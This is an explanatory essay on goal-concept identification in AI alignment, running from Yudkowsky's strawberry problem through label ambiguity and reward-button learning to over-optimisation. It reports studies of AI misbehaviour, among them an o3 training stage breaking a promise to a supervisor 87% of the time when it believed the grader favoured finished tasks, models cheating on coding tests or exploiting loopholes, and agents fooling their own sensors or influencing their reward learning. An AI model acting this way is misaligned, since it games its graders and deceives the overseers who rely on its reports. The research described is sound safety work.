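# Goal-concept identification: how to tell an AI which outcome a task is meant to produce

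## What is the problem, and how does it differ from teaching an AI human values?

Goal-concept identification is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It concerns small requests, such as asking an AI for a strawberry. The AI has to end up aiming at strawberries and not at something else that happens to fit the instruction. The standard form of the request comes from *Goal-concept identification*, a short page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, last edited on 15 April 2016: "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

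The page first appeared on Arbital, a website its makers hoped would become a successor to Wikipedia. By the time the project ended in 2017, Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words there, mostly on alignment. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team behind the forum LessWrong has since worked with MIRI to move the public pages to the forum. The pages are closer to working notes than to papers. Many are unfinished, and some of the best material is in the comments.

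### Concepts, utilities and tasks

A concept here is a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into positive instances, which fall under the concept, and negative instances, which do not. A garden strawberry is a positive instance of "strawberry" and a plastic one is a negative instance. A goal concept sorts whole states of the world in the same way. If the goal is for Sally to have a strawberry, states in which she has one are positive instances, and states in which she has only a plastic one, or nothing, are negative instances.

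A utility function U assigns a real number, or score, to every world-state. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest average score, weighting each possible world-state by its probability. A goal concept C is a special case of a utility function in which every score is either 0 or 1.

Yudkowsky had in mind the kind of machine described in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an artificial general intelligence that carries out a series of human orders, each of which a bounded amount of effort can complete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term aims on its own. A genie can ask its users questions before and during the work, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. It may also be easier to describe how to do one task safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, than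 to describe everything that people care about. The hope is that building a genie instead of a sovereign might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

### Why values might be harder than strawberries

That comparison relies on Yudkowsky's claim, in *Complexity of value*, that what people value has high algorithmic complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that captures it is long. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These can't be reduced to one another. A weak machine that cared only about happiness might well give people more freedom, since freedom tends to make them happier, but a powerful one would take the more direct route of producing a great many brains set to maximum happiness.

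Yudkowsky adds that values are fragile. Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it, if the missing bytes said that somebody must be conscious to enjoy the result.

Yudkowsky's argument that the specification will not compress is weaker than it looks, because it relies on a fact about random strings, and evolution and upbringing did not produce human values at random. He writes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 (the true share is far smaller, about 1 in 10²⁴). *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues instead that values have a generative, rational structure, so a machine could infer some of a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. If that is right, there are fewer independent facts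 to convey than Yudkowsky supposes, though perhaps still far too many for anyone to write down.

The part of the thesis that matters more for the strawberry task is Yudkowsky's contrast between values and factual reasoning. He thinks factual reasoning, unlike value, has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Natural selection shaped people to find fruit trees and avoid snakes, and the same abilities later let them work out how the planets move. He doesn't expect values to generalize in this way, so an AI that behaves well on problems A, B and C may behave badly on D.

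Whether a red object grew on a plant or came out of a mould is a question of fact, so by Yudkowsky's own contrast, an AI that becomes good at answering factual questions in general should become good at answering this one. That is probably the best reason to think goal-concept identification is easier than teaching an AI human values. But the concept of a strawberry is still hard to write down formally, even though the request is simple for people, who easily agree on what a strawberry is. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody could write by hand a formal rule that recognises cats in pictures, and the same is true of strawberries.

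### What the strawberry request leaves out

Yudkowsky excludes from the problem the question of whether the AI's plan is acceptable. The AI might get a real strawberry by mugging someone for it, and a strawberry classifier would count the result as a success. He leaves that to a larger problem, which Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* defines: the AI has to identify outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task, find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them, and let the user confirm by further questions that the plan is acceptable. Goal-concept identification is part of identifying the outcomes. Yudkowsky also excludes side effects, and with them the full content of human values, since even fetching a strawberry could have distant consequences that bear on those values.

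Finally, Yudkowsky sets aside philosophical doubt about what "strawberry" ought to mean. He assumes that people have a good enough sense of the word "so long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool it". This condition matters a lot, because an AI that searches hard for whatever passes as a strawberry may fool that sense without anyone having planned it.

The remaining problem is the local one of distinguishing edible strawberries from plastic ones, and nontoxic strawberries from poisonous ones, well enough for the task "just give Sally a strawberry". The second distinction depends partly on human values. A botanist would still call a poisoned strawberry a strawberry, but it fails as a goal because Sally is going to eat it and people should not be poisoned. Yudkowsky does not mention this. The exclusions make the evaluative part of the problem much smaller, but they do not remove it.

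A goal concept also covers only the end state, not how the AI should reach it or how hard it should try, so Yudkowsky expects to use it together with other safeguards, such as conservatism, low impact and mild optimization. Conservatism keeps the AI close to the examples it has seen. Arbital's *Low impact* defines a low-impact agent as one that tries to avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. Arbital's *Mild optimization* defines a mild optimizer as one that does a task well enough and then stops trying to improve its score.

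This division of labour is appealing because "have fewer side effects" may be simpler to teach than "have no bad side effects", since "bad" depends on all of human values. But nobody had managed to specify the simpler goal. An AI told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible might do so but keep the annual number of deaths constant by other means, which is low impact by one plausible measure but clearly not what anyone meant. Arbital has a page of such cases. Some of the difficulty that the strawberry problem leaves out therefore reappears in its companion problems.

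Yudkowsky filed the problem under value identification, the part of alignment that deals with specifying valuable outcomes to an advanced AI and telling them apart from the rest. Arbital's *Value identification problem* puts several others beside it:

- the happiness maximizer, and edge instantiation, in which an AI asked to make people happy fills the universe with the smallest objects capable of happiness;
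- identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data, or how to get from images of healthy patients to a goal about the patients;
- environmental goals, or how to have an AI aim at outcomes in the world and not at its own input;
- ontology identification, or how to connect a utility function to the AI's model of the world when the designers do not know what that model will look like.

These problems overlap. Three weeks earlier, Yudkowsky's *Task identification problem* had described almost the same difficulty from the perspective of users, who must tell an AI "genie" its next task and which outcomes would fulfil it. He thought this looked like "primarily a communication problem", but warned that with some designs, users might be unable to use plain language and have to rely on labelled training data.

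### Painting all the cars pink

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines asking an AI to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and to do only that. The AI must first identify the right goal, and a picture of a pink car in front of a webcam does not settle what that goal is. Whether the rest of the machine then works towards the goal is a separate question.

The word "just" is a separate matter. An AI that ignored it might fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars. It might paint everything pink to be sure of covering every object that could count as a car, or build a second AI to do these things for it. Using safe means is another separate matter. The AI should not shoot people who stand between the painter and the car, or use poisonous paint because it is cheaper. Yudkowsky also asks for an abort button that stops both the AI and any machines it has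 released, and for a rule against gathering more resources than the job needs.

Suppose the AI has a perfect classifier for "every car is pink". The classifier would still accept a world in which everything else is pink too, or one in which bystanders have died, so better goal identification would prevent neither outcome. Yudkowsky's list contains one failure of a different kind, in which the AI paints the cars white because white looks pink under pink light. A good classifier would reject that outcome because the cars are not pink. Goal-concept identification is about failures of this kind, such as the white cars and the plastic strawberry.

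Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), objected to dividing the problem this way. In his comments under Yudkowsky's list, he proposed that an AI should treat "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. Success at painting would be one consideration among several. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn from those rejections without a separate theory of impact. He thought it was an empirical question which parts would prove hard to learn.

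He went further in the discussion of Arbital's genies, arguing that an AI can hardly carry out instructions unless it can predict its user fairly well, and that an AI with that ability could often guess the instructions too. He concluded that restricting it to narrow, explicit goals adds little safety and takes a great deal of human time. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious, low-impact AI could plausibly make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-run effects of AI burrito-making on society. Yudkowsky also thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be a lot harder to build than a genie.

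Much of the case for treating the strawberry problem separately depends on how this disagreement is resolved. If learning what a person means by "strawberry" requires most of what is needed to learn their wishes, the strawberry problem is hardly narrower than the problem of learning those wishes. Neither man had experimental evidence on this question, and both argued from what they expected of future systems.

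### What is a goal concept, exactly?

Christiano raised a more basic doubt in a comment on the strawberry page. He thought it would be hard to separate these problems, or to tell which were real, until someone was more specific about what goals and concepts are. He also asked what the whole system would look like, even very roughly.

Yudkowsky answered that such questions have obvious "unbounded formulations", meaning descriptions of programs that would do the job given unlimited computing power. The usual example is chess. Claude Shannon described in 1950 how to play perfectly by searching every legal continuation, but no real computer could do this, and a machine didn't beat the world champion until 1997. In an idealised agent of this sort, the goal is a separate component that a designer can inspect or replace. Yudkowsky defined a concept as anything that classifies states of the world,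 sharply or fuzzily, into positive and negative instances. A goal concept describes the set of worlds that a satisficing agent is trying to steer towards.

"Satisficing" means accepting an option that is good enough rather than seeking the best. The definition needs the word because a two-valued goal does not by itself make an agent stop. Arbital's example is an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. If it maximises expected utility, it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and it can keep trying to raise that chance until it runs out of energy. A satisficer would accept any plan above some threshold, say 0.95. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance also clears that threshold, so a satisficer may still choose an extreme plan, though it doesn't have to. The same strawberry concept could therefore be fairly harmless in one agent and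 dangerous in another, depending on how each chooses between plans.

Christiano then asked how communicating a goal concept differs from communicating a goal, and whether the problem was just value learning for values that are simple (to us), local and philosophically unproblematic. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He said that communicating a goal means communicating a goal concept to an agent that will then optimise for it. But he wanted separate terms, because people were using "value" both for learning any criterion of success and for learning what is actually right. For the first, he suggested the accurate but awkward term "outcome-preference-criterion learning".

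Christiano and Yudkowsky roughly agreed that the problem is an easy part of value learning. The definition also separates the content of a goal from the machinery that pursues it, which helps in working out which of the two caused a failure. Christiano asked for a picture of the whole system, and Yudkowsky only partly answered. He conceded that in a neural network trained by reinforcement to produce actions (a policy), the notion of a separable goal is "more ephemeral". Training adjusts the whole network together, so there may be no distinct part where the strawberry classifier would go. This concession matters more now than it did in 2016, because neural networks have since become the main approach to advanced AI and are the case people most need to understand.

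A network without a separate goal can still bring Sally the wrong thing. It may also contain something that corresponds to strawberries, whether or not its behaviour depends on it. Christiano's organisation, ARC, later studied how to find such things. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a toy version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, where gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid. The method looks for the reason behind particular correlations in a model's output and uses that reason to identify a structure inside the model. According to ARC, the method does not depend on the toy setting and should work equally well for picking out a strawberry in a model built on quantum field theory.

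## Why do labelled examples not settle what the AI should aim at?

Nobody can write down a rule for recognising strawberries, so the obvious way to teach an AI the concept is to show it strawberries and other objects, each labelled as a positive or negative instance. But any finite set of labelled examples fits more than one concept, and an AI that has learned the wrong one may make no mistakes in training.

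### Pixels and strawberries

An AI that views a strawberry through a webcam receives only a grid of pixels. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, distinguishes two kinds of goal that the AI might learn from those pixels. A sensory goal is about the pixels themselves, and the AI could achieve it by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam. An environmental goal is about whatever in the world causes the pixels. Almost everything people ask for is environmental, so designers need a way to teach environmental goals.

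Yudkowsky proposed a toy version of the problem, which he still thought pretty difficult. Somebody would have to exhibit an algorithm that meets five conditions:

- it has a causal model of its environment;
- it can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of sense data;
- it can learn a goal concept and pursue it;
- it could fool its own senses or make fake objects;
- it nevertheless pursues only the goal about the causes.

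If the AI had no chance to cheat, the demonstration would prove little, because an AI with the sensory goal would behave just like one with the environmental goal.

A real robot may once have failed a test like this by accident. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, Christiano repeated a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, whose robot was supposed to put a block in a slot. The robot held the block far from the slot, but in a position where its cameras showed the block in the slot. Christiano thought the researchers had fixed this by giving the robot data about its joint positions. The story is second-hand, and Christiano said it did not show the full difficulty.

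Adding sensors worked for the robot, but Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, doubt that it will work for much more capable systems, which could fool all the sensors at once. Their example is an AI that has to put a sandwich in a room. They suggest starting from the AI's own model of the world. A person puts a real sandwich in the room, and the designers record the state G that the AI takes the world to be in. A function φ then reduces any state S to a short list of numbers, and the AI scores S by how close it comes to the example:

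U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

The result depends on what information φ keeps. If φ keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, it should separate a sandwich from a printed photograph of one, because the two would look different once the camera moved. It may not separate a sandwich from a perfect simulation, because an AI that replaced its camera feed with the simulation would keep seeing a sandwich whatever it did next.

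Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that φ should change only slowly. Just before the AI enters the simulation, it can still look around and find no sandwich, so φ should place that moment far from G. A slowly changing φ could not jump to G a moment later. They had not formalised or tested this idea.

### The button and the strawberry

An AI with an environmental goal can still aim at the wrong part of the environment. In Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person, User1, places various objects there. Another, User2, watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry on the pedestal, and the AI treats each press as the label for a positive instance. A chain of causes produces the labels:

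strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 puts it on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges it to be a strawberry → User2 presses the button

The designers want the AI to aim at strawberries, but its evidence comes from the end of the causal chain that leads from a strawberry to a button press. "Things from strawberry farms", "things that User2 takes for strawberries" and "events that end with the button going down" may all separate the training cases well. An AI that learned to aim at button presses could make a convincing plastic strawberry, or build a small robot to press the button.

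Yudkowsky thinks that concepts later in the causal chain that produces the labels should predict them better, if the AI is smart enough to understand those concepts. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Neither strawberries nor User2's beliefs can explain that label, but a concept of what causes button presses can, because it can include peel on the floor. Leaving strawberries out of this concept doesn't make its predictions worse, because strawberries affect the labels only by causing presses. Yudkowsky concludes that, in the limit of advanced intelligence, the best classifier will always take into account User2 and anything else that might press the button.

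An invented example shows how far this is true. Suppose User2 labels 1,000 objects and gets 10 of them wrong, each time for a reason that the AI could detect. One standard way to compare two rules is to count the bits needed to write down each rule, and add the bits needed to record the labels for someone who already knows the rule. "Strawberry, plus 1% random error" leaves a little uncertainty about every label, which costs

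1,000 × (−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99) ≈ 81 bits.

A rule that predicts every button press leaves no uncertainty about the labels, so it needs no extra bits to encode them. It is preferred if its description is less than 81 bits longer than that of the strawberry rule. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, that limit grows to about 808 bits, while the rule stays the same length. More data of the same quality therefore makes the problem worse. Better labelling helps, since one mistake in 1,000 labels lowers the limit to about 11 bits. With no mistakes, both rules fit perfectly and the strawberry rule is preferred because it is simpler.

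So "always" is too strong. A full model of button presses predicts the labels at least as well as the strawberry concept does, but it predicts them better only if there are labelling mistakes that the AI can predict. The model's length also matters, because eighty-one bits is about ten characters of text, far too little to describe User2's psychology from scratch. But an advanced AI would probably already have a detailed model of people, and referring to it might take only a few bits. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore more convincing for such an AI than for an ordinary image classifier, and the fault may not appear until the AI is capable enough to model User2.

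Clean labels might not be enough either, because the reward button may be a simpler concept than the intended goal. *Reward button alignment* argues that a button press is a salient event just before the reward, so an AI can learn to value it more easily than something abstract. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and no observation can refute this. If they are right, only the agent's prior assumptions can lead it to treat the strawberry as the goal.

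Yudkowsky discussed several remedies. A conservative AI might buy the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket as its trainers did. A more specialised algorithm would look for a direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the label, and would be barred from explanations that involve User2 or force on the button. He worried that an advanced AI would get round this ban by attributing very complicated properties to the object that amount to a hidden model of User2's reactions. Designers might prevent this by limiting the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI had learned it well enough. Yudkowsky did not think the problem impossible, and he suggested studying it with a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes and a button that the AI can press itself.

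### Noticing that there are two concepts

The strawberry and the button are an example of inductive ambiguity, in which more than one fairly simple concept fits the same labelled examples. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* introduces it with an old fable about a neural network trained to detect enemy tanks hidden in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

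The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions and suggests they began with a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s. But similar things do happen. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that identified types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. It was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which depended on the day each slide was made.

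Asking the user about borderline cases may not help. An AI that has learned "bright picture" instead of "tank" will look for borderline cases of brightness, so it might show the user random pixels at medium brightness. The user sees no tanks and says no each time. The AI then places its boundary more exactly, at a very sunny level, but still uses the wrong concept. It needed to detect that the user might have meant something other than brightness. Arbital suggests blocking the learned concept and training the algorithm again to see whether it finds a substantially different one that also fits.

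One commenter on the page thought that a moderately sophisticated AI could work out what a person would say about the two candidates, so the hard part was making it care about the answer. Another replied that the designers cannot assume the AI already knows what a "user" is or what users want if it also has to learn these things from examples.

Two established methods keep several concepts under consideration. In active learning, the algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the data reasonably well and asks for labels that would rule some of them out, so it might ask about a tank on a cloudy day. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning is stricter. The algorithm classifies a case only if all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer, and otherwise asks a person. Under certain conditions, it asks a limited number of questions and makes no serious errors. But as Taylor and colleagues explain,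 efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be correct. Active learning usually assumes either that the hypotheses are simple or that future cases will resemble the training data. The second assumption is likely to be false for an AI that makes new objects for itself.

How the AI asks also matters. Suppose it is unsure whether User2 means "strawberry" or "whatever looks like a strawberry to me". To find out, it makes a convincing plastic strawberry and puts it on the pedestal. User2 is fooled and presses the button, which seems to confirm the wrong concept. If the AI wonders whether the goal is just to have the button pressed, it can press the button itself, and the label will again be positive. In both cases, the AI's test makes the label unreliable. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that, before making anything, the AI should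 explain the rival concepts to the user or describe a hypothetical object in enough detail that the user can see it is a fake.

An AI might also have a reason to influence which goal it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues consider an agent that learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it. Such an agent may deliberately push the learning in one direction, or refuse to learn.

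### Carrying a concept into new situations

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on that paper, has since tried to make an AI find the rival concepts on its own. He describes this approach, called concept extrapolation, in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In his example, every smiling face in the training images has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". Later the AI gains the ability to change the words. The expression and the word no longer go together, so the AI should generate two candidate goals, one for each. New images can reveal this split even without labels.

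In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a simple video game. In training, the coin that earns the reward is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" describe the goal equally well. In testing, the coin can be anywhere, and an ordinary agent runs to the right and often ignores the coin. Their agent looked at 50 of the changed levels, without rewards, and produced both descriptions as candidates. One version then pursued the average of the two. In another, a person chose between two pictures of success, which gave the agent one bit of information.

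| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy of moving right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| New agent, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| New agent, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The improvement from one human choice is impressive, but the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates it, since the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, so the result is hard to check. This particular game has a simpler fix. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth. That works if the designers know which feature to vary. The hope is that concept extrapolation would work without that knowledge.

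Both candidate goals in the game are about the game world and neither is about the reward signal, so the game does not test the harder case of the button. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong accepts that the signal itself always fits the training data best. But he believes that "real people are happy" fits nearly as well, and much better than anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers could rule out the signal, the next-best candidate would be roughly what they wanted. He says he has not proved this.

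Concepts can also diverge because the AI's understanding of the world changes. This is the problem of ontology identification. The usual example, which Armstrong credits to Yudkowsky, is an AI that should make diamonds. Its designers might define a diamond as carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. If the AI later replaces its model of atoms with a deeper theory of physics, "carbon atom" may no longer appear in the model, and something has to connect the old goal to the new description. Armstrong proposes starting from the situations in which people first collected diamonds, where their preferences were clear, and extending the concept from there without sudden reversals. For a strawberry, this is probably a smaller worry than the button, since no discovery in physics is likely to change which objects Sally can eat.

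### Do trained models follow the task or the grader?

Large language models now have something very like User2's button. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The developers want the model to do the task, but the scores come from the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a model follows the developers' wishes or the grader. They studied four stages from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training.

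Ordinary behaviour cannot answer the question, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers act alike whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If G is the grader, D is the other party and f is the style, the measure is

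rate of f when G prefers f and D does not − rate of f when D prefers f and G does not.

A positive number means that the model follows the grader's preference. Telling the model only what the grader prefers would not have worked, because it might have treated users as wanting the same thing. Each stage of o3 needed 36 separately trained copies, one for every combination of three choices of style, six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and two directions for each pairing.

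Averaged over 14 coding tests, models from later stages followed the grader's preferences more, while results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. The clearest result came from a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish the job. A late-stage model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, but 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. An early-stage model broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

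Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose training was known. On one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests. In the same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 2 and 15 points.

This is the best evidence so far that Yudkowsky's worry applies to real systems, because the model's choices depended on what it believed about the source of its labels. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and less certain. The measure also does not show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

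The 81-bit example suggests one reason more training might have this effect. "Do what the grader rewards" is a single rule that works on thousands of different tasks, so the complexity it adds is spread over all of them. *Physics of RL* finds something similar in a mathematical toy model, where sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very unlikely.

An unintended trait can spread even when the grader makes no mistakes. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that a trait becomes more common if it tends to accompany good actions, even though it is not part of the reward function. A flawed grader makes the problem worse. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models into four games with deliberate loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

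Even so, a model need not end up aiming at the last link in the causal chain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that do equally well in training and are "simple but not excessively causally downstream". According to the paper, it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because developers can change the training so that a model with the intended goal scores almost as well.

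## What happens when a learned concept is maximised, and can a narrower concept help?

Suppose training has gone well, and the AI aims at strawberries rather than at the button. It still has to choose an object to bring to Sally, and a capable AI does this by searching for whatever scores highest on its learned concept. That concept may be wrong about the object the search finds, even if it sorts every training example correctly.

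### Options nobody thought of

A designer gives an AI a goal U in the hope of promoting V, which stands for whatever the designer really values. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how this can fail even after careful thought. Let N be the set of options that the designer considered, and M the larger set that the AI can find. E[U | π] is the expected score if the AI takes option π, and argmax picks out the option with the highest expected score. The best-scoring option in N is π₁, the best-scoring option in M is π₀, and π₀ is worth far less than π₁ by the designer's own standard:

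argmax (π in N) E[U | π] = π₁

argmax (π in M) E[U | π] = π₀

E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁]

An AI that finds a higher-scoring option than its designer found may be working as intended. Choosing that option is a failure when the loss of V is large.

Arbital's example comes from a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to keep getting better at compressing its sensory data, which means finding shorter and shorter descriptions of what it observes. A scientific law summarises many observations, so he expected such an AI to do science and make art (π₁). Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would instead build a device that encrypts long runs of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key (π₀).

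To see why this scores well, suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a 256-bit key. Until the AI has the key, the stream looks random and takes about a million bits to record. Once it has the key, the AI can record the stream with little more than the key and a note that the message was all 1s. If the device did this every second, science could hardly match its score, but nobody would value the result.

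Testing may not reveal π₀. If an early version of the AI cannot build the device, it does art and science, and its designers see a system that works as they hoped. A later, more capable version can build the device, so its behaviour changes even though its goal has not. Arbital calls this a context disaster. The same formulas apply if N is the set of options available during development and M is the set available after a gain in capability. A context disaster can also happen with a strawberry classifier that an AI learned from examples, where no designer reasoned about the maximum.

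### Why the best-scoring outcome tends to be extreme

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes a special case of the unforeseen maximum. It claims that the highest-scoring outcome will usually lie at an edge of what is possible, and that people would consider it a very strange instance of what they asked for, or not an instance at all. The standard example comes from Bill Hibbard's suggestion to train AIs to recognise smiling people in pictures and then to make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces.

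Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who gave a general reason to expect this: if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, the optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The size of a smiling face is one such variable. A kilogram of matter makes ten faces of 100 grams each, or a billion faces of a microgram each, so an AI that maximises the number of smiling faces will make them as small as it can.

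Russell's "often" matters because not every feature goes to an extreme. The faces become extremely small because smaller faces leave more matter for other faces. Their colour would stay whatever it happened to be, unless some colour took fewer resources to produce. In the strawberry task the AI needs only one object, so the pressure towards extremes comes from other factors, such as the resources needed to make the object or the classifier's confidence in it. An AI that maximised the classifier's confidence might make something redder and more regular than any real strawberry.

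A yes-or-no goal does not remove the pressure to maximise, because the AI can keep raising its chance of success, as in the example of the single pink car. Suppose someone asks an AI to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If the score rises with the amount of water, the AI floods the building. If the score is 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less, the AI may still flood the building, because having many helpers constantly refill the cauldron raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. The expected score rises by only 0.0009, but any gain is enough when the goal includes no penalty for flooding.

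A penalty of 0.001 for flooding would reverse the choice, but the designer would have to think of flooding beforehand. Other patches tend to replace one problem with another. In an example from Arbital, an AI that may not move more than 50 kilograms of material obeys the rule by building light machines that build further machines. A satisficer may also choose the flood, because one of the procedures that propose plans to it might favour extreme ones for a trivial reason, such as that they take less disk space to work out.

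For the argument to hold, the AI must search more widely than its designers can, and some stage of the search must favour the top-scoring options. The AI must also not automatically care what people meant. This is possible under the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Finally, human values must be complex. If they were simple, designers could write them down in full and the AI could maximise them safely.

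For maximisation to do harm, the concept's errors must also grow in the direction of the search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a case in which they do not. If a learned score equals the true value plus a constant, it is wrong about every option but ranks them all correctly, so maximising it does no harm. Similarly, a classifier whose only fault was to reject wild strawberries would never lead an AI to bring Sally a bad one.

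*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a version of the argument that applies to an AI maximising a fixed goal about outcomes. Any particular safe outcome may be unattainable, so the designers have to give the AI enough information to identify many of them. If a capable AI could bring about any given outcome only one time in a million, the designers would need to cover roughly a million safe outcomes. Marklund and colleagues think this would take far more information than anyone could supply.

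Their main theorem, however, assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another. This assumption fits strawberries poorly, because one good example reveals a lot about the next. They also prove a weaker result for clusters of outcomes that all have the same value. They accept that most known cases of AIs exploiting a flawed goal are benign, and show that limiting how hard the AI optimises can make even a poor goal useful.

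### Over-optimisation in trained models

Experiments on language models show a mild form of the predicted pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, a cheap AI judge scored each answer against a checklist. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions, but its grades were not used in training.

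Both judges' scores rose at first. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell by 21.5 points by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising. Late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit. Scoring each step on a random half of the checklist, so that no single item was always worth exploiting, reduced the fall to 16.4 points.

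Length behaved much as Russell's argument predicts. The checklist rewarded structure and did not discourage padding, and the model's answers grew to the length limit. But a padded answer is a familiar kind of bad answer, very different from a molecular smiley face. The stronger judge is itself an AI, so the exact size of the fall in its score is uncertain, but a constant bias could not have made that score fall while the other judge's rose.

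Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how far a learned score can take a model. A large AI stood in for human taste and chose between up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models learned to predict its choices. The true gain from optimising those predictions grew roughly as

√min(log C, K),

where C is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimisation moves the model from its starting point. Once K passes log C, further optimisation brings no more benefit and may do harm. More data helps very slowly. If the law held exactly, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴ of them, or a trillion. The method only selected or reweighted answers that an ordinary model would give, so it had little chance to produce bizarre ones. It supports the claim that a learned concept can bear only so much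 optimisation, and leaves open what lies beyond the limit.

### Staying close to the examples

If the dangerous cases lie far from the training examples, one remedy is to keep the AI near them. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* asks for a concept that is simple but also admits as few cases as possible. Suppose a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fall under a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit:

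| Rule | How many numbers it admits |
|---|---|
| Odd | Infinitely many |
| Odd, from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime, from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

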